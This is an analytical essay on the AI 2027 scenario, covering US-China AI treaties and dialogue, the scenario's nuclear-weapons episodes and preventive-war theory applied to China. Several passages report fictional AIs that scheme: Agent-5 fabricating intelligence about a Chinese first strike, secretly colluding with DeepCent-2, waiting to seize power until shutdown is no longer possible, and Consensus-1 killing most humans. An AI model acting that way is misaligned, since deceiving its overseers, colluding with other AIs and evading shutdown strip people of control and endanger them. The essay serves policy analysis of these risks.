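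Draft treaties to stop the development of superintelligence usually limit how much computation a training run may use, and call for inspectors to track chips and check their use. Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit. If ordinary research halves the computation needed for a given ability every year, the same limit permits eight times as much effective training after three years. With a multiplier of 10, the halving would take about five weeks, and a year of research would weaken the limit about a thousandfold, unless diminishing returns slowed progress first. So the drafts also try to restrict research on dangerous methods. Inspectors would find these restrictions much harder to check, since researchers can work on ideas without a large data center.

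The scenario's creators have since proposed a treaty, "Plan A", that avoids most of the slowdown ending's tricks. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post summarizing the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, with no global regulator. About 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open projects.

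Money is therefore a small obstacle compared with politics, as in the scenario. The proposers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt it. The plan's large advantage over the 2028 deal is that it could work with both governments fully informed. But it needs to start early, before either country depends on an AI it can't check.

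### What the real talks have produced

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", but China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to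 the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19, and to meet again in Miami in December. None of the aims Bessent listed would limit what either country may build, or let one inspect the other's data centers. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the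 American lead. The scenario's US government neglects arms control in August 2027 for the same reason.

Even so, the real governments are talking about AI almost a year earlier than that, and an incident channel could have helped at two points in the scenario. In October 2027 Beijing, which already has the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy, learns from a newspaper that the model may be misaligned. A direct warning would have been faster and more detailed, though it is hard to imagine the President sending one while his advisers insist that a few months' lead will decide the future. In June 2028 the Americans do warn China about DeepCent-2, but China doesn't believe them. Shared tests might have helped more there, if the two countries had agreed on the methods and run the tests together before DeepCent-2 took over data center security.

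The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, goes further. It recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement is possible if both sides later want one. In the scenario, the two countries work on verification technology separately, and in December 2027 neither trusts it enough to sign.

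## Where do nuclear weapons appear in the scenario, and why are none used?

After talks fail in December 2027, the United States and China, both nuclear powers, are racing for the same technology with no agreement to restrain them. Nobody in *AI 2027* fires a nuclear weapon, but people and AIs raise the possibility several times, in both endings. By 2029 in the race ending, both countries have new missiles and new missile defenses.

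| When | Path | Where nuclear weapons come in |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Common | American officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether the two countries could then avoid nuclear war |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | China considers war; a footnote compares the situation to nuclear deterrence |
| December 2027 | Race | Agent-5 puts off a coup, partly because people still control nuclear weapons |
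| February 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-3 warns the President that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | The President races anyway, expecting that a deal could stop a war before it went nuclear |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Russia, far behind in AI, hints at its nuclear deterrent |
| 2028 | Race | Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike |
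| 2028 | Race | Agent-5's ideas for American weapons include drones that hunt nuclear submarines |
| 2029 | Race | Both countries have new interceptors for long-range missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept |

AI 2027 treats nuclear war as a real danger but never depicts it. It also leaves nuclear weapons out of some places where a reader might expect them. The appendices on verification, power grabs and treaties between superintelligences don't mention them. When the White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centers, nobody asks whether China would respond with nuclear weapons.

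### The question of August 2027

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. AI could weaken that capability by finding hidden missiles and submarines, helping to shoot down surviving missiles, or cutting leaders off from their forces. In August 2027, American defense officials start to take this threat seriously, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the mood in the government to the worst part of the Cold War.

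Nobody in the story answers the officials' question of whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. The diplomats' search for a way to avoid nuclear war also conflicts with the government's effort to extend the American lead. If AI can undermine deterrence, a bigger lead gives China more reason to fear for its nuclear forces. If it can't, the race is safer, but the lead loses much of its military value.

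The President also worries about whether he can safely connect AIs to military command networks. According to a footnote, the military hasn't yet connected the newest models, though it has tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance. In the race ending, the generals overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop in 2028. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether that includes nuclear forces.

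### "We win, they lose"

The most direct warning of nuclear war in *AI 2027* comes in the slowdown ending. By February 2028 OpenBrain has regained a small lead, and the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It sets out three strategies. The United States could hold its AIs back, but China would then overtake it. It could race until it was able to defeat China militarily or bring it down from the inside, but China might notice and go to war, "including potentially nuclear war." Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Safer-3 hasn't ruled out losing control of its successors, and that a deal would also give it time to reduce that risk.

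The President consults his advisers and the Oversight Committee and chooses to race. The reasoning is that China might not go to war after all, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear.

Safer-3 tells the President that the Chinese are "already making vague threats to that effect." The scenario never shows these threats, and "that effect" could mean war in general or nuclear war in particular.

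The President's bet looks poor even on his own assumptions. Suppose victory is worth 1 to him, a deal is worth *D*, and nuclear war is worth −*K*. If racing leads to nuclear war with probability *p*, and to victory otherwise, its expected value is 1 − *p*(1 + *K*). Racing is better than a deal only if *p* is below (1 − *D*)/(1 + *K*). A deal that achieves most of what each side wants might be worth 0.8. If nuclear war were nine times as bad as victory is good, *p* would have to be below 2 percent for racing to be the better choice.

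Suppose "perhaps" means a 50 percent chance that China doesn't fight, and "probably" means an 80 percent chance of a deal in time. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, which is five times the limit. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is biased in the President's favor because it ignores the harm of a conventional war and assumes that the United States would otherwise be certain to win.

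The President could reply that no deal was available, because the talks had failed two months earlier. If the alternative to racing is worth zero, the limit rises to 10 percent and the bet breaks even. If the alternative is losing to China, racing looks better still. So his decision depends on whether China would have accepted a deal in February. China had wanted one in December, when the obstacles were mainly political, so a President who took the nuclear warning seriously had good reason to try again.

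The President's hope that a war would stop in time has precedents. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969 and then negotiated. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and in May 2025, and both times they stopped without using nuclear weapons. But none of these governments thought it would lose its independence by stopping. The President would also have less time than they did. With the two sides' progress multipliers at 200 and 150, each month of fighting would add about 50 months of research, at the old human pace, to the American lead, if the data centers kept running. China's position would weaken every week, which gives it reason either to settle or to escalate quickly.

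In the story, the gamble succeeds. China doesn't go to war, and because the President ran that risk for five months, the treaty he accepts in July has secret terms much better for the United States than a February compromise would have had.

### Nuclear weapons in the race ending

In the race ending, nuclear weapons help deter an AI before they play any part between the United States and China. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly seize power, but people could probably still shut it down. According to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, people still have more physical power, including access to nuclear weapons, and might stop Agent-5 for good or set it back for a long time. Agent-5 therefore decides to be patient, since starting to colonize space a few years later would lose it only a tiny fraction of the resources it hopes to reach.

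The following year, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to develop drones, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Readers don't learn whether China has any such plan. Agent-5 may have made this up, since it is already secretly cooperating with DeepCent-2 and both AIs gain from an arms race.

Agent-5's proposals would also help the United States carry out a first strike. The notes list undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, then attack them all at once "to neutralize a second-strike." Kokotajlo and Lifland think this might take a few thousand drones. Together with interceptors to stop the surviving missiles, the drones would give the United States much of what it needs for a disarming attack. It is unclear in the story whether anyone builds the drones, but both countries have new interceptors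 by 2029.

In theory, this should be the most dangerous period in the race ending. Each military believes the other is preparing terrifying weapons, and each can see the other's missile defenses improving. Leaders who expect to lose their deterrent have a reason to act while they still have it. But the AIs advising both sides want them to fear each other without going to war. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the 2029 peace deal by saying that the two AIs didn't want to have to fight each other. A nuclear war would presumably also destroy many of the data centers and power plants the AIs depend on.

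After that, nuclear weapons no longer appear in the story. When Consensus-1 releases its biological weapons in mid-2030, most people die within hours and drones kill the survivors, including "sailors on submarines." Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea so that their crews can retaliate after a catastrophe, but no crew in the story tries to. A crew would have had no enemy country to blame, and Consensus-1's factories already cover large parts of the world.

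### What the authors say about war

None of these passages explains why the weapons stay unused. One takeaway on the AI 2027 site is that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender." The reasoning is that the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage, so the others will push for an agreement to prevent that, and without one they may go to war rather than surrender. The story never shows a war. Both endings include a deal, and the slowdown treaty is also close to a surrender.

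Scott Alexander explains the logic of war more fully in his essay on the scenario's lessons, where he compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. A country that hears its rival will have the bomb next year, and expects the rival to use it, can surrender or try something desperate to stop the program. The country that already has the bomb is tempted to attack before its monopoly ends. The United States could have done this to the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to. Alexander thinks superintelligence could give a similar advantage, but that the dangerous period could also offer a chance for a deal. His comparison makes war seem a natural result of the race, so its absence from the scenario is more noticeable.

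More recently, Kokotajlo has been more explicit about the danger. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that racing to superintelligence creates five huge problems, including World War III. But the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he wrote with five co-authors, sums up the earlier forecast by saying the race would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power," without listing war. The two statements are consistent if the team sees war as a serious risk on the way to one of those outcomes, but neither explains why the story contains no war.

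Eli Lifland came closest to an explanation when he told Filan that the team's method leaves out drastic events, but he didn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Possible reasons

The rest is inference from the text. The lack of nuclear use most needs explaining between November 2027 and July 2028, when people still make the decisions in Beijing. After that, peace holds in both endings because the AIs would rather bargain than fight. In the race ending, their influence starts earlier in 2028.

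The method that Lifland described explains a good deal. Suppose that each of the eight months from December 2027 to July 2028 carried the same risk of nuclear use:

| Risk per month | Risk over eight months |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 8% | 49% |

In every row, the most likely story is still one in which no nuclear weapons are used. So a scenario without nuclear use is compatible with almost any view of the danger, except the view that nuclear war is more likely than not.

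Another, simpler reason in the slowdown ending is that the team was trying to write a good outcome. They have said they had no particular result in mind when they wrote the race ending. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control, and they say in a footnote that this was harder because they were "trying to get it to reach a good outcome." A nuclear war in the spring of 2028 would have defeated that purpose. This ending contains the clearest nuclear warning, but the team had decided in advance that things would go fairly well, so it is a mistake to read the peaceful spring of 2028 as a forecast that China would back down.

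The scenario's focus on misalignment is probably another reason no nuclear weapons are used. If the United States and China had destroyed each other first, the scenario could not have shown what Agent-4's successors wanted. In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 to forecasting World War III in 2027, and they think AI is the bigger departure from the past. Including a nuclear war would have added a second nearly impossible forecast to the one they were already attempting.

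Within the story, Chinese leaders may not know how far behind they are. In February 2028, DeepCent-1 gives them much the same advice that Safer-3 gives the President, so it is probably telling them that China could win the race. A government that thinks it has a decent chance of winning has little reason to start a nuclear war. This explanation works less well for November 2027 in the race ending, when the General Secretary is frightened enough to offer unprecedented concessions.

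Speed might explain that case, since only about a month passes between the President's refusal and the arrival of superintelligence, leaving little time for a leadership to agree on the most dangerous decision it could make. But this argument is weak, because the missiles already exist, and leaders who think they have only weeks left might take risks they would reject if they had a year.

### The tabletop exercises

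The team's roughly 25 tabletop exercises could provide evidence about how people behave in such a crisis. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be concrete about strategy, and that they explored many other branches while writing. They don't report in the scenario how many games ended in war or whether any player used a nuclear weapon.

Even a full record of the games would be limited evidence. If no one had used a nuclear weapon in 25 games, the true rate in such games could still be as high as 11 percent, because at that rate 25 games would have about a 5 percent chance of including no nuclear use. The players also know that nobody will die, which could make them either more reckless than real leaders or more willing to try a clever deal.

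Intelligence Rising is a similar game in which teams play states and AI companies. Its facilitators published their observations from 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The facilitators concluded that AI races were destabilizing and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. These observations broadly fit AI 2027, with its late treaties and cyberattacks, but they don't provide a rate of nuclear use.

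### War in other scenarios

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, covers the same race without characters or a monthly plot. Aschenbrenner also expects AI to automate AI research in the late 2020s, but he is more direct about nuclear weapons than the AI 2027 team. He argues that a lead of a year or two could be enough to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent, through better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones and better missile defenses. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead to offer China a deal, in which it would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use its advantage against China. This is close to the President following Safer-3's second and third strategies in sequence, and it has the same weakness, which is that China would have to hold back while the United States built up a lead that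 could disarm it.

In Joshua Clymer's short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a misaligned AI uses false intelligence to trick the American and Chinese governments into war, then attacks humanity with engineered pathogens. It keeps the war conventional because a nuclear exchange would destroy the electronics and power plants it needs. Clymer states this reason explicitly, and it would also suit Agent-5. His AI uses the rivalry to start a war, while Agent-5 uses it to get an arms race and a peace treaty. Both kill most of humanity with biological weapons.

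*AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, is the most useful comparison because much of the same team wrote it. Axios covered it in July in *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 was a best guess, while AI 2040 is a recommendation and deliberately optimistic about the government's choices. In it, the two countries slow down, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of it but isn't listed as a co-author this time, stresses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only the Americans behave unusually well. Everyone else acts naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

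The new scenario also includes an answer to the problem of war that is missing from AI 2027. The two countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each could destroy the other's AI chips. Unlike the Pentagon's secret plan in AI 2027, this threat is open and mutual. Losing data centers is far less terrible than losing cities, so a threat against data centers is more believable. But carrying it out by force would still mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

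## Would Chinese leaders choose nuclear use rather than lose the race?

By November 2027, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the General Secretary fears for his government and the American President has refused his offer of a pause. China's conventional weapons can hardly reach the American data centers, but hundreds of its nuclear warheads could. The story never shows the General Secretary thinking about these warheads, though a real leader in his position surely would. There is a well-developed theory of when a losing state deliberately starts a war.

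### Why a losing state might attack

War is costly for both sides, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds two convincing explanations for why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. Each may know things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and have reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some settlement to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it and nobody could stop it.

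Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to take advantage of its rival, but the rival has little reason to trust the promise, because the state will be able to force concessions once it is stronger. If the rival expects to decline far enough, it may do better to fight while it still has a chance. In Fearon's account, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion and understands the other side's motives perfectly.

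Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." In his view, this fear didn't cause the war by itself, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one. Powell (2006) later argued that preventive war and the other commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

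Superintelligence could produce a larger and faster shift in power than anything in 1914. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a state which breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses, so its earlier promises wouldn't bind it. The post estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Rivals might accept another country's superintelligence if they were guaranteed a share of the benefits, but nobody can give that guarantee.

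This helps explain why the General Secretary asks in November 2027 for a pause, which would stop the shift in power, rather than an American promise to behave well after it. The President could also have reduced the danger by giving away some of the sources of his new strength. Fearon notes that European great powers sometimes let their rivals make matching territorial gains for this reason. The modern equivalent would be to let China have more chips, but Washington has just tightened its export controls.

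The President may also be misjudging China's resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria because the Tsar and his advisers thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan attacked even though its chief of staff put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty. The President's refusals are uncomfortably similar to Russia's, although Japan had a fair chance of winning and didn't face nuclear retaliation.

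### A two-period example

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state bargain over endless rounds. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p₁* now and *p₂* later. Both states give the next round a weight of *δ*, a number below 1, compared with the present one, and *c* is the cost of war to the declining state. The declining state attacks when *δp₂* − *p₁* is greater than *c*(1 − *δ*)². A large expected shift in power therefore makes war more likely, and a high cost makes it less likely.

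A two-round example, which is not Fearon's and uses invented numbers, applies this logic to China. Each round has a prize worth 1. The United States would win a war today with probability *p* and is certain to win one later. War reduces China's payoff by *c*. If China fights today and wins, it keeps the prize in both rounds, so fighting is worth 2(1 − *p*) − *c*. If it stays at peace, the United States can offer it at most today's prize, worth 1, because the United States will take everything tomorrow. So China fights if 2(1 − *p*) − *c* exceeds 1.

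| Case | *p* | *c* | Value of fighting | Most China can get from peace | Does China fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good odds, cheap war | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| Good odds, costly war | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Poor odds, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | No |

In the top row China fights even though the United States offers everything it has to offer today.

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises *c*, the expected cost of war. Suppose a war costs 0.2 if it stays conventional and 10 more if the United States retaliates with nuclear weapons. With *p* at 0.3, China fights only if the expected cost is below 0.4, so a 2 percent risk of retaliation is enough to deter it.

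Whether the cost of war deters a government depends on how it compares with the whole future the government expects to lose. Over ten rounds instead of two, fighting is worth 10(1 − *p*) − *c*, and China would fight at any cost below 6 with good odds, or below 3 with poor ones. A 20 percent risk of retaliation, which brings the cost to 2.2, would no longer deter it in either case.

Leaders may also care more about staying in power than about the prize. If losing power costs them an extra *L*, whether they lose it in a war today or have to give it up tomorrow, they fight when (1 − *p*)(2 + *L*) − *c* exceeds 1. In the middle row's costly war, which they would otherwise avoid, they fight when *L* is above about 1.1. With *L* at 3, fighting is worth −0.7 to them and peace −2, so they fight.

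That gamble makes sense only if winning would keep them in power. If nuclear retaliation would end their rule anyway, they lose *L* whether or not they fight, so *L* drops out and the comparison is again 0.2 against 1. A leader who cares only about his own survival therefore has a strong reason to take risks, but little reason to start a nuclear war that he wouldn't survive.

China's odds are also worse than the table assumes. By the earlier estimate for November 2027, attacking the scattered American data centers might remove only a tenth of the danger. If that means a *p* of 0.9, even a war that does China little harm makes sense only for leaders with an *L* above 10. Nuclear weapons would improve the odds, since they could reach many more data centers, but they would increase the harm by much more.

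### Does Beijing think its survival is at stake?

The example assumes that Chinese leaders expect to lose everything tomorrow. Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026 doesn't look like that of a government that expects this. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and emphasized practical applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also focus on using AI throughout industry.

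Some of Beijing's decisions are hard to reconcile with fear of an imminent American victory. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A government that expected to lose its independence within a year or two would probably have taken every chip it could get.

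Beijing still appears to consider AI important. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that China wanted to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions than the state's plans suggest. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also be more worried in private than in public, since announcing that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could alarm their own people.

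The evidence fits a Chinese government that sees AI as a long economic and military contest and considers being a few months behind bad but not disastrous. In AI 2027, the General Secretary holds roughly this view until 2026, then changes his mind within about a year. Real leaders could also change their minds after a sudden military demonstration or a convincing intelligence report. Until they do, the stakes in the example are much too high, and China has little reason to fight even a conventional war over AI.

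Taiwan is different because Beijing has tied it to its legitimacy for decades. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Party's survival. A crisis that combined Taiwan with AI would therefore be more dangerous than a crisis about AI alone.

### The arsenal and the pledge

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. China has an estimated 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles that could reach the continental United States, and over 300 of these may have missiles assigned, with more than 400 warheads between them. Since 2020 it has been building about 350 new silos, mostly in three northern desert fields. It also has six ballistic missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each, and perhaps 100 warheads for the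 DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam.

These numbers are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they haven't seen widespread loading of missiles there in satellite images. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would imply roughly 750 to 780 at the end of 2027 if growth were steady. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of estimating China's arsenal and quotes an American general saying that China had outpaced every estimate. But older forecasts were far too high. In 1984 American military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and China still had only about 200 in 2020. Anywhere in this range, China could already destroy many American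 cities but would have far fewer warheads than the United States.

China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls their release. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges of the missile force make it less likely that he would hand warheads to commanders in normal times. In a crisis, China would raise the alert level in stages and move warheads to their launchers. Chinese leaders who suddenly decided to use nuclear weapons would therefore have to prepare them first, and American intelligence might see this.

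China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. A government white paper repeated the pledge in late 2025, with the words "at any time and under any circumstances." Taken literally, the pledge rules out using nuclear weapons to stop an American AI project, a cyberattack or even a coup.

China's no-first-use pledge probably has limits. Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China could use nuclear weapons if someone attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon thinks Beijing might also use them after a non-nuclear attack on its command systems, or one with effects comparable to a nuclear strike. An American AI that disabled China's missiles would arguably fit that description, but building a better AI would not. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has departed from its policy. They also report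 that many experts think a Chinese first strike would make strategic sense in very few situations.

China's no-first-use pledge is better evidence of how its forces plan and train than of what a desperate leader would do, because no one could punish Beijing quickly enough to matter if it broke the pledge.

### Could AI take away China's ability to retaliate?

How much China loses by coming second depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. In the two-period example, China gets nothing tomorrow because the United States can take everything. If nuclear retaliation let China keep more than 0.2 of tomorrow's prize, it would choose peace even in the top row.

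Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think deterrence will probably survive. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, they discussed how AI might defeat a second strike and how a defender could respond.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and modern submarines make very little noise. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys, and Chinese submarines usually stay close to home, where China can protect them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, but it could never have been sure of sinking them all at once.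 China is in a somewhat weaker position than the Soviet Union was, because it has only six ballistic missile submarines to hide.

Mobile launchers are a better target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI could search them and narrow down where each truck might be. The cheapest countermeasures are low-tech, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving. China could use some of these without advanced AI, even if it fell far behind in the race.

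Shooting down the missiles would take longer. Winter-Levy cited a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Another post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, adds that the Trump administration estimated that building its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years, which the post calls generous. It also argues that a country could deliver nuclear weapons by torpedo or smuggle them in.

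An attacker has to meet an extremely high standard. Suppose 400 Chinese warheads could reach the United States and each one's fate were independent of the others. American attacks and defenses together would have to stop each warhead with 99.987 percent reliability to have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all. At 99.75 percent, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one got through.

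A successful cyberattack could stop many launches at once, so the assumption of independence would no longer hold. Lalwani and Winter-Levy regard this as the most uncertain part of the problem. An attacker might delay orders long enough to find and destroy the launchers. But nuclear networks have many backups, and the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system without risking war. The President would also be unable to verify an AI's claim to have found every Chinese weapon.

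*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. Missile defense is uneconomical if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it becomes economical if AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000. A country with a large lead could then afford thousands of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each one would cost more than the means to defeat it. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to an attack.

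Pimpale expects this by the mid-2030s. AI 2027 compresses it to a year or so: submarine-hunting drones are on Agent-5's list in 2028, and new interceptors arrive by 2029. Even on that schedule, China's missiles would work in the winter of 2027, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, so the General Secretary doesn't have to choose between nuclear war and surrender in November. He could wait, build up his forces, and threaten war when the first large deployment of interceptors begins. Waiting is risky if he fears a cyberattack or a coup, which could come much sooner, but it is a real alternative to immediate nuclear use.

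*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even with a large lead, because China would use its own AI industry to make its forces harder to destroy. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a similar but broader criticism of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objecting that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay the same. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer by 2029, yet a biological weapon kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second strongest can install air filters and disease sensors. He also expects software security to favor the defender eventually, because developers with access to good AI will find their own bugs first.

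Buterin doesn't discuss nuclear weapons, but his argument applies even better to them. People have to block nearly all of a plague to survive it, while a country can deter an attack if just a few of its missiles would survive. He writes that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an attacker. In the scenario, China is also months behind, not decades, and has the second-best AI to help it hide its launchers.

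There are two problems with relying on this in AI 2027. By December 2027, a gap of a few months amounts to a great deal of research, and Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic when one side is very far ahead. DeepCent-2, which would have to design the protection for China's missiles, is also disloyal and would rather bargain with the American AI. In late 2027 the General Secretary doesn't know for certain that it is disloyal, so he would probably overestimate his deterrent, which makes a desperate decision less likely.

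### When American leaders considered attacking first

Other prominent Americans besides John von Neumann thought about using the atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in a speech for a war to compel peace. The head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter he could break up Russia's "A-bomb nests" in a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

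The case for attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s was weaker than Scott Alexander suggests in his Astral Codex Ten essay, where he says that the logic was sound and that Americans held back because they weren't "psychos". The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and little idea where the Soviet program's main sites were. It also thought it had more time than it did, because the CIA's most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. NSC-68, the government's review of strategy in April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack alone probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that most Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

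President Eisenhower considered preventive war even after the Soviet Union had ended the American nuclear monopoly. In a September 1953 memo, written while both countries were developing hydrogen bombs, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his official strategy rejected preventive war. He had concluded that even if the United States won a nuclear war, it would be left to govern a ruined world.

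American officials next debated whether to attack China's nuclear program. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would help to limit the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials studied air strikes, sabotage by agents and a raid by commandos from Taiwan. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack, which might miss some sites and would only delay the program. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16.

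American leaders decided against an attack partly because they doubted it would work and feared the war that would follow. Both reasons apply more strongly to China in 2027. It would be attacking a stronger country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and it couldn't be sure of destroying the AI project, because the model's weights would fit on a few hard drives.

But American leaders also thought they could live with the result. After the Soviet test they faced parity at worst, and in 1964 they still had an enormous advantage over China. The General Secretary expects to end up defenseless. These cases show that leaders can resist strong arguments for preventive war, but not what leaders do when they think the alternative is the end of their rule.

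### Threats, limited use and all-out attack

A Chinese nuclear threat is much more likely than Chinese nuclear use. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will accept a higher risk. In November 2027 that favors China, which is defending its government against a President who wants to keep a three-month lead. Beijing wouldn't have to publicly break its pledge. It could take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles where American satellites would notice, then repeat its offer of a pause.

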